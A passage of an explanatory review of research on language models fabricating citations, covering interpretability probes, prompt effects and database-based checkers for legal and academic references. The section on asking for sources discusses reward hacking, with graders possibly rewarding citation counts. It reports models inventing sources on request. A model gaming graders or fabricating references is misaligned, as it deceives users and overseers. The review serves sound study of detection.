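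Amplifying the chosen neurons had much larger effects, but the experiment had no control that amplified random neurons. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced correct authors to zero as well, which looks more like general damage to the model's recall than a specific effect on whether it invents titles. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these neurons affect citations, but switching them off does very little to prevent fabrication.

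### A probe for truth and a probe for citations

Naboulsi tested the prediction that a probe for truth in general would also detect fabricated citations. Before questioning any model, Naboulsi publicly registered the prediction and the threshold for success, an AUC of 0.70. The registered plan was to probe a 70-billion-parameter model, but the money ran out, so Naboulsi used the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, compressed to fit on a desktop graphics card.

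The general probe was trained on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated true from false well on new statements of the same kind, with an AUC of 0.947. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations from Tülu's answers to the study's 900 questions, of which 2,363 were fabricated, and its AUC was 0.434. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625, so this result is no different from guessing. Choosing another layer would not have helped, since the highest AUC at any layer was 0.528.

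In a secondary test, also registered in advance, a probe trained on 2,294 of the citations themselves reached an AUC of 0.886 on 2,293 citations from different questions. Activations over real and fabricated citations therefore do differ, but not in the same way as activations over true and false statements.

Hard questions lead to more fabrication, so the citation probe might have been detecting difficult questions instead of bad citations. To check this, Naboulsi measured how readily the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave any citation for each question, and trained a second "difficulty" probe to predict that from the same activations. As a fabrication detector, the difficulty probe had an AUC of only 0.522. On obscure and unanswerable questions alone, the citation probe had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.530 for the difficulty probe.

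This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though the measure was crude. It was based on four answers per question, so it had only five possible values, and a base model may fail to cite anything for reasons other than difficulty. The check also doesn't rule out that the probe was detecting the citation's style. The prompt may also have helped the probe, because Naboulsi recorded the activations with the original prompt in place, and some prompts led to far more fabrication than others.

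### Asking for sources

Naboulsi's main experiment measured how much the prompt affects how often models fabricate citations. It used twelve versions, or checkpoints, of open models, taken from the base model and three stages of post-training. Each checkpoint answered all 900 questions with each of four prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The figures below are a statistical model's estimates of how often an answer contained a fabricated citation.

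| | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The request therefore raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained checkpoints than in base ones. After Naboulsi added three checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. Before a correction to the citation labels, the differences were 33.5 and 28.9 points.

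Base models rarely cite anything, so the drop in those models is not a sign of honesty. Only 5% of answers from the base version of OLMo 2, another open model, contained a citation. But the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added checkpoints, cited often, and the share of its answers with a fabricated citation rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for sources. The increase in post-trained models was nearly the same in both sets of checkpoints, so it is the more dependable finding.

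Longer answers have more room for citations, so the third prompt was a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources. In post-trained checkpoints, 45% of these answers contained a fabricated citation, about 28 percentage points lower than when citations were requested. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of requesting citations.

Naboulsi's proposed explanation is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to track. During post-training, human or automated graders may reward answers for citing sources without checking that those sources exist. To test whether this is plausible, Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding the number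 of citations.

A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for two citations will supply two whether or not it remembers any. Naboulsi acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because that would require changing the reward during training. Instruction-following fits one result better: most of the rise in fabrication was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure real sources, but it did not.

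Either way, missing knowledge can't be the whole cause of fabricated citations. Each model had the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge, under both prompts, yet it fabricated far more under one of them. Chatbot users who demand sources may therefore get more invented ones. A fourth prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the share of answers with any citation dropped from 68% to 32%.

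### Detecting invented names as a model writes

A probe can also run while a model is writing and flag a suspicious name as soon as it appears. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect invented people, dates, places, organizations and citations. They had Llama and other open models write long answers, some about landmark court cases and some with references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or other detail and labeled it as supported or not.

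The probe scores every token, and each name receives the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score suits citations, where a single wrong number can be the only error. The researchers trained plain probes and a stronger version that also slightly adjusts the language model's weights.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the plain probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the stronger one 0.90. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, had an AUC of 0.71. Probes also need much less compute, because they use activations that the model computes anyway.

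The stronger probe detected 72% of the invented items, with a false alarm rate of 10%. If it worked equally well on a list of 100 references, 5 of them fabricated, it would flag three or four of the fabricated ones and nine or ten real ones. These rates combine citations with other kinds of detail, so the rates for citations alone could be higher or lower. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. In one of their experiments, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a probe score got too high. Reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

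The labels are a particular concern for obscure sources. When Claude couldn't find enough information about a name, the researchers treated it as invented. A real district court ruling that is hard to find online would therefore be labeled a fabrication, and the probe would learn to flag similar rulings. In a test with known errors, the labeling process caught 81% of them but marked 16% of the correct details as wrong.

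Obeso and colleagues also warn that their method is not designed to detect errors in how real things relate to each other. A mismatched citation is one such error.

### Comparing probes with the text alone

The classifier Naser trained only on the text of citations had an AUC of 0.876, close to the 0.886 of Naboulsi's probe. The two used different citations, so the figures don't show which is better. But because text alone can produce an AUC near 0.88, a probe with a similar AUC isn't enough to establish that activations contain information beyond the wording. To establish that, researchers would need to train both kinds of classifier on the same citations and report the difference.

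Studies that made such comparisons on other tasks have had mixed results. The closest to citation checking is *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), in which one task depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. A classifier that used only the identifier had an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen's answers. Adding activations to the full set of output-based clues improved the AUC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. There was little room left for improvement, so the activations may have contained the same information as those clues. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations improved the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.

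Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether probes predict if a model will answer correctly better than classifiers that read only the question. The gain depended on the model. For Qwen3 1.7B, the activations added about three percentage points of accuracy or less, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions.

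*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained the right and wrong answers, and simply comparing their words often worked very well without using activations. This comparison had an AUC of 0.89 on a set of legal questions that the paper credits to Dahl and colleagues. In a collection without this flaw, probes trained on labeled examples still had an average AUC of 0.88 across twelve models. In another, which tested for answers unfaithful to supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

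*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes. But it also describes a puzzle about movements on a grid, in which the wording gave no clue to whether the answer was correct. When the paths were short enough for the model to partly follow, a probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a score taken from the model's output. A citation test that also removed clues from the wording would be much more informative than the existing ones.

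### From "decodable" to "the model knows"

Naboulsi claims only that a signal associated with fabrication is decodable, meaning that a probe can extract it from the model's activations. Naboulsi explicitly rejects concluding from this that the model knows which of its citations are fake.

The model uses its activations over a title to predict what comes next, so they must carry information about the title's words. A probe can therefore probably extract many facts about the text, such as whether the title is long or the year is recent. If fabricated citations tend to have fewer authors and later years, as they did in Naser's data, a probe can learn to combine these clues. It learns which clues matter from labels based on databases, so some of the detector's knowledge comes from those labels and not from the language model.

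The probe may also be detecting familiarity. Models encode whether a name is familiar, but familiar names can also lead them to wrong answers, as in the association errors that Cheang and colleagues studied.

Recombined citations would make a better test, because recognizing the separate parts wouldn't help. A tester could swap the reporter citations within many pairs of real cases. Every case name and every reporter citation would then appear once in a correct pairing and once in a mismatched one, so a probe that did better than chance would have to be using the model's memory of which name goes with which citation. None of the probe studies described here did this.

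Even then, the model might not use the information when it answers. Kazei changed Qwen3 1.7B's activations to push it toward declining questions it had been getting wrong. The model then began most of its answers like a refusal, but only about a third of them turned into actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked just as well. The change seems to have affected how the answer began rather than what the model knew.

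A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information either. The general truth probe scored no better than chance on Tülu's citations, although a second probe could distinguish the real ones from the fabricated ones using the same activations. A model could also store information in a form that a logistic regression can't extract.

### Other people's citations, other fields and other models

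Chen and colleagues and Naboulsi tested probes on each model's own citations, but a person checking a bibliography has citations that someone else wrote. A probe can also be run on text the model didn't write. Obeso and colleagues tried their probes on answers written by other models, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. That is encouraging, but it would also be expected if probes rely on features of the text that different models' fabrications share.

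Citations written by people are likely to be harder for a probe to classify. A model generated the real citations in the probe's training data, so most of them are to famous works. Because the probe was trained on few real citations to obscure works, it could mistake many such citations for fabrications. The Bielik models' activations had a similar weakness with obscure names.

Evidence conflicts on whether probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. Obeso and colleagues' probes did just as well on medical answers, which were not in their training data, as on the general ones. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside the data they were trained on. For citations, Chen and colleagues used only computer science, and Naboulsi trained and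 tested on the same three fields, so neither result shows how a probe trained on computer science papers would do on court cases.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. Kazei moved probes between three sets of questions without retraining them. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common outcome, while those for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), probes separated questions that a model could answer from ones it always got wrong, with an AUC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. The length of the question and the popularity of its subject explained little of the probes' performance. The comparison left out questions that a model sometimes gets right, which are probably the hardest to classify.

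Each language model needs its own probe, because activations have different meanings in different models, but the training examples can be reused. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on text from Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUC was within 0.02 of the AUC of a probe trained on Mistral's own text.

Users of commercial chatbots normally can't run a probe, because these services return text but not activations. They could run the citations through an open model instead, but the probe would then depend on what that model had learned. The models in these experiments have at most 72 billion parameters and are older than the best current models, so they have probably retained fewer obscure sources.

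## Letting a model look the source up

A model with access to a database can check a citation without remembering it. In a test from Princeton, GPT-5 flagged every non-existent case when it could search. A checker built on GPT-5.6 Luna caught about three times as many faulty academic references as the same model did from memory. The hardest part is interpreting a search that finds nothing, because even large databases lack some real sources.

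### The lookup procedure

A person or a model can check a citation in five steps:

1. Extract the citation and split it into its parts.
2. Look up its identifier, which is the reporter citation or database number for a case and the DOI or preprint number for an article.
3. Compare the name, date and other details in the record with those in the citation.
4. If the lookup finds nothing, search elsewhere by name, and then by any distinctive wording.
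5. Return "found", "contradicted" or "not settled", with a link to the evidence.

"Found" means that a record of the source itself agrees with the citation. "Contradicted" means that the identifier leads to a different source, or that a reliable record conflicts with the citation. Everything else is "not settled", including a citation that is missing from one database.

The fake *Varghese* opinion cites *Zicherman* with a reporter citation that leads to another case, which contradicts the citation. But *Zicherman* is a real case, so a checker should search for the name even after finding a contradiction.

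The comparison in step 3 has to allow for incomplete or differing records. Tong and colleagues built a checker called CiteAnchor that marks each part of a reference as a match, a conflict or missing. A database record without page numbers can't be used to check the pages in the reference. A preprint and its published version may have different years. Databases that collect records from elsewhere often have incomplete author lists, so CiteAnchor treats extra authors in the reference as a conflict only if two independent records lack them.

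The comparison is necessary even when the identifier works. Of the faulty references that Tong and colleagues could not trace to a unique source, 39 had preprint numbers. Thirty-five of those numbers were valid, but none led to a paper with the cited title.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues released LePhantomCite, a test of legal citation checking, in May 2026. It has 1,300 short texts. 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers put errors into half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements about what a case decided, which the researchers took from Dahl and colleagues' data and checked by hand against Westlaw. They set aside 390 of the 1,300 texts for testing.

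They tested five models with and without tools. With tools, a model could take up to 30 steps per text. At each step it chose one action, such as looking up a reporter citation in CourtListener, searching the web, or searching the text of an opinion it had fetched. It also kept a list of the citations and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. The instructions were to try the citation lookup first and to search the web only if CourtListener's results were inconclusive.

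In the table, recall (the detection rate) covers all types of error, including wrong pages, misquotations and misrepresented decisions. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 82.8% | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% | 20.2% |
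| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7% | 59.8% | 28.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.9% | 57.7% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% |

Tools raised every model's recall, but more than half of GPT-5's flags were still wrong. With tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash found more errors but raised so many more false alarms that its precision fell. Precision would be lower for all five models in real briefs, where errors are usually rarer than in this test.

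With tools, GPT-5 flagged 100% of the non-existent citations and 97.1% of those with mismatched names. Qwen3.5-27B did nearly as well, at 96.8% and 94.1%. The published percentages imply that the test had only 31 non-existent citations and 68 mismatches, so GPT-5's true miss rate for non-existent citations could be as high as about 10%. Many of these citations also had implausible volumes or reporters, which made them easier to reject than usual.

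Liu and colleagues break down the results by error type only for the runs with tools, so it is impossible to tell how much searching helped with non-existent citations. GPT-5 may have caught many of them without searching.

The overall recall figures may also be slightly too high. GPT-5's results for the separate error types imply an overall recall of about 77% rather than 82.8%, possibly because the scoring formula counts correct flags rather than distinct errors, so a model that flags the same error twice can get credit twice.

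GPT-5 found only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, because free databases often lack official page breaks. It also used its steps inefficiently, looking up the same citation more than once in 31.8% of runs, usually after the first lookup had failed. It reached the 30-step limit in 36.7% of runs, and running out of steps caused a quarter of the missed errors that the researchers examined.

GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 steps per text, or roughly five per citation. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking them all this way could take about 5,000 steps.

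### Real cases that the database lacks

The test set also contains 129 real citations that CourtListener's lookup can't find. The researchers left these unaltered, so any model that flagged one as an error raised a false alarm.

| Model, with tools | Non-existent citations flagged | Real citations missing from CourtListener flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.3% | 43.4% |
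| Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.8% | 65.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B looks almost as good as GPT-5 in the first column, but it also flagged two thirds of the real citations missing from CourtListener. Liu and colleagues explain that weaker models tend to treat a case's absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication, while stronger ones look for the case elsewhere.

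Such gaps are common. The briefs that the researchers originally downloaded contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener's lookup failed for 2,854 of them (about 10%). Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A free database may have a decision, or at least a record of the lawsuit, without the number a commercial publisher gave the decision.

One of the briefs cited a decision as "Evans, 1996 WL 451054". GPT-5 checked it as follows:

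1. It looked up the number in CourtListener, which returned "not found".
2. It marked the citation as pending and noted that the decision might be available only on Westlaw.
3. It searched the web for the number alone.
4. The first result was a PDF from a civil rights archive at the University of Michigan. The text gave the same Westlaw number, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the name Joy Evans.
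5. It marked the case's existence and name as verified, but left open whether the decision supported the brief's claim and whether the page numbers were right.

If GPT-5 had stopped after the first step and flagged the citation, it would have accused the brief's author of inventing a real case.

GPT-5 looked up another citation, *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise*, 2010 WL 1727844, in CourtListener three times without success. It then searched the web for the brief's description of the ruling and found it on a federal government website. The decision's date matched the one in the citation. GPT-5 marked the citation as correct, although none of its searches had confirmed the Westlaw number. The case clearly exists, but this check would not have caught a wrong digit in the number.

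GPT-5 did not verify most of the 129 missing citations. According to the paper's main text, it confirmed 24 through other sources and left 60 unsettled. The appendix gives these figures as 41 and 40, and notes that GPT-5 never checked some of the others. Both versions imply that its low false alarm rate came partly from withholding judgment. That is the right response to an inconclusive search, but the user needs to see which citations are unsettled. In this test, the model returned only a list of errors, so an unsettled citation looked the same as a verified one.

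### How many missing citations are fabricated

Suppose a court clerk looks up 1,000 citations, 50 of them fabricated, in a database that lacks 10% of the real ones. The clerk finds none of the 50 fabricated citations, but also fails to find 95 of the 950 real ones. Of the 145 citations the clerk can't find, only 50, or 34%, are fabricated.

If only 10 of the 1,000 citations were fabricated, the lookup would fail for those 10 and for 99 real ones. About 9% of the citations it couldn't find would be fabricated. A failed lookup is therefore weaker evidence of fabrication in a set of filings with few fabricated citations.

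Further searching improves these odds. At the rates in the table above, GPT-5 would flag all 50 fabricated citations and about 23 of the 95 missing real ones, so 68% of its flags on missing citations would be right. Qwen3.5-27B would flag about 48 of the fabricated citations and 63 of the missing real ones, so 44% of its flags would be right.

The kind of citation matters as well, because the gaps are mostly in Westlaw and Lexis numbers. To see how much, suppose that the clerk's citations divide like this:

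| | Real, found | Real, missing | Fabricated | Share of missing citations that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed reporter citations | 835 | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| Westlaw or Lexis numbers only | 20 | 80 | 10 | 11% |

These figures are invented, but the totals are the same as before. A missing citation would usually be fabricated if it is to a reporter, but real if it is a Westlaw number. The clerk can often check whether a reporter citation is real by opening the volume.

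An empty result is also stronger evidence that a source doesn't exist if the database is nearly complete. CanLII, a free Canadian database, has nearly all court judgments since 2001. One Canadian tribunal noted that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't expect the same, because people without a commercial subscription have no comparable database. However, CanLII did not allow automated agents to search it when Liu and colleagues reported their results, so a model couldn't use it the way GPT-5 used CourtListener.

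### Checkers for academic references

Several groups published checkers for academic references in 2026. They all compare each reference with database records, but differ in how many sources they search and what they do when a search fails.

CiteAnchor first works out whether a reference is to a paper, a book or a web page. It then tries saved records, identifiers and academic databases, and uses Google or Google Scholar only if these produce no plausible match. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest. Of the 3,356 references that Tong and colleagues used for their closed-book test, 87% needed no commercial web search, and the fixed rules settled 80%.

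CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, flagged 378 of the 467 faulty references, while Luna working from memory flagged 120. Both wrongly flagged 54 of the 2,889 good ones, so looking the references up more than tripled the number of errors found without adding false alarms.

This improvement depends on how the checker uses what it finds. When Tong and colleagues gave Luna the same records but asked for a verdict in a single step, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.64. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 run up to five database lookups per reference and interpret the results itself. Its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but so did its false alarm rate, from 41.1% to 47.8%. They observed that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

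GPT-5.1 did much better when Kim and colleagues first ran their lookup program, bibtex-updater, and gave the model only the references the program couldn't decide on. The detection rate was 97.4% and the false alarm rate 3.9%. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper bound.

CiteAnchor has no "not settled" verdict, so it labels a reference as fake if it finds no matching work in any of its sources. A real report or book chapter that those sources don't index would get the same label. In the run with Luna, 220 of its 432 flags were for references with no match, and Tong and colleagues do not report how many of those 220 were wrong.

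CiteTracer, a system by Li and colleagues, allows for uncertainty. Its possible verdicts are "real", "hallucinated" and "potential", which covers cases such as a nickname in place of an author's full name or a page number that no database records. Several language-model agents read the reference, collect evidence, compare the details and give a verdict. The system first checks saved records and any link in the reference, then eight academic sources, and finally the web, stopping as soon as the evidence confirms the reference.

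CiteTracer flagged 99.8% of references with an altered detail and 3.3% of real ones when the references were supplied as structured data. It labeled another 2.3% of the real ones as "potential". When it read the references from a PDF, it flagged 6.8% of the real ones, so mistakes in extracting a reference can cause false alarms. The real references in this test came from databases like the ones CiteTracer searches, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher for works that these databases lack.

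The simplest of the three is the AtomGPT reference checker, which Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe. A language model extracts the parts of a reference, and the program looks for the closest papers in a single index, Semantic Scholar. It scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 for similarity and combines them:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

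A score of at least 80 means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the program can't extract the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in their place.

Oddly, this rule can give a reference a higher score for having no authors than for having the wrong ones. An invented reference with the title of a real paper, entirely wrong authors and no journal scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, which is "partial". If the same reference has no authors, it scores 100 and the program verifies it. Two of the fabricated references that the checker accepted had no extracted authors.

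Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. It labeled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. It caught most of the fabrications because their authors were wrong. Titles scored 62 on average, while authors scored 8 in the references with extracted authors. The formula nevertheless gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors.

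| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from memory | 26% | 1.9% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 1.9% |
| CiteAnchor with OpenResearcher-30B-A3B | 82% | 4.4% |
| CiteTracer, structured data | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| CiteTracer, PDF | 99.8% | 6.8% |
| AtomGPT checker | 66%, or 94% counting "partial" | Not tested |

The first three rows are directly comparable because they use the same references. The other rows come from different tests. For instance, CiteTracer's faulty references each had one altered detail, while the faulty references in the first three rows came from real papers.

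### Why a test also needs real references

All 100 references in the AtomGPT test were fabricated, so the test could not measure how often the checker flags real references as fabricated, as Neralla and colleagues acknowledge. That rate could well be high, because a real paper that is missing from Semantic Scholar may score close to zero, and so will any reference for which the service is too busy to return results.

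The same limitation applies to CiteTracer's results on the 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers. CiteTracer flagged 929, or 97.1%, and labeled the other 28 as "potential". This is good evidence that it can detect the kind of fabrications people actually submit.

CiteAnchor's false alarm rate with Luna is low, but many of its flags could still be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, it would flag about 8 of them and about 19 good ones, so only about 30% of its flags would be right. According to Kim and colleagues, the organizers of ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, reported a significant false alarm rate from the automated checker they used. A person should therefore look at the evidence for each flag before accusing anyone.

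### Invented references that appear in search results

A search can also fail by finding pages that repeat an invented reference. One example is "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", the reference with another paper's preprint number that Luna accepted from memory. Tong and colleagues found that this reference also appears on the web, and that Luna still accepted it when able to search. The checker from CiteAudit's creators, also running on Luna, accepted it too, citing a web page that reproduced the title and authors.

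CiteAnchor rejected the reference because the preprint number led elsewhere and no database had a record of the title. Its rules for papers also don't accept ordinary web pages as evidence, or Google Scholar entries that come only from other papers' reference lists. These entries are a particular risk when many papers repeat the same invented source, such as the article that several papers attributed to Ben Williamson, because each new paper that cites it gives a search engine another page to find.

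Legal searches have a similar problem. Castel's sanctions order names *Varghese* and gives its citation, so a full-text search of court decisions can return a real opinion that mentions the fake case. A checker that counts search results might take this as confirmation unless it also reads the order, which describes *Varghese* as nonexistent.

This evidence shows that an invented reference can mislead a checker that searches the web, but not how often. It is still better to keep web search, because CiteAnchor's F1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.73 without Google and Google Scholar. The checker should return "found" only after it finds a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page, a library entry or the full text.

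### What a successful lookup leaves unchecked

Finding a case doesn't show that it supports the claim it's cited for. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, the range that UNC Law Library cites, and Westlaw's tool had the highest rate.

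Those rates are not the share of answers with invented cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Many of the errors involved real cases:

- Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had decided.
- Lexis+ AI relied on a California decision, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned it.
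- When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

All of these cases would pass an existence check. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To catch one, a reader has to open the decision, separate what the court decided from what the parties argued, and check whether a later court overruled it. The tools have had more than two years to improve, so these rates probably don't describe the current versions.

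Access to the open web doesn't necessarily make a model better at this kind of checking. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) gave GPT-4o 500 claims about American law, written in everyday language. The model had to decide whether Supreme Court decisions supported each claim, refuted it, or had supported it but were since overruled. It also had to pick out the relevant cases from a list of 3,299 real ones. Its verdicts were right for 68.4% of the claims without search and 65.6% with web search.

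That difference is only 14 claims, so it could be due to chance. GPT-4o also named the right cases slightly less often when it could search. Putta and colleagues explain that the searches sometimes returned loosely related cases, or cases that weren't on the list. They recommend restricting searches to a validated set of cases and ranking the results more carefully.
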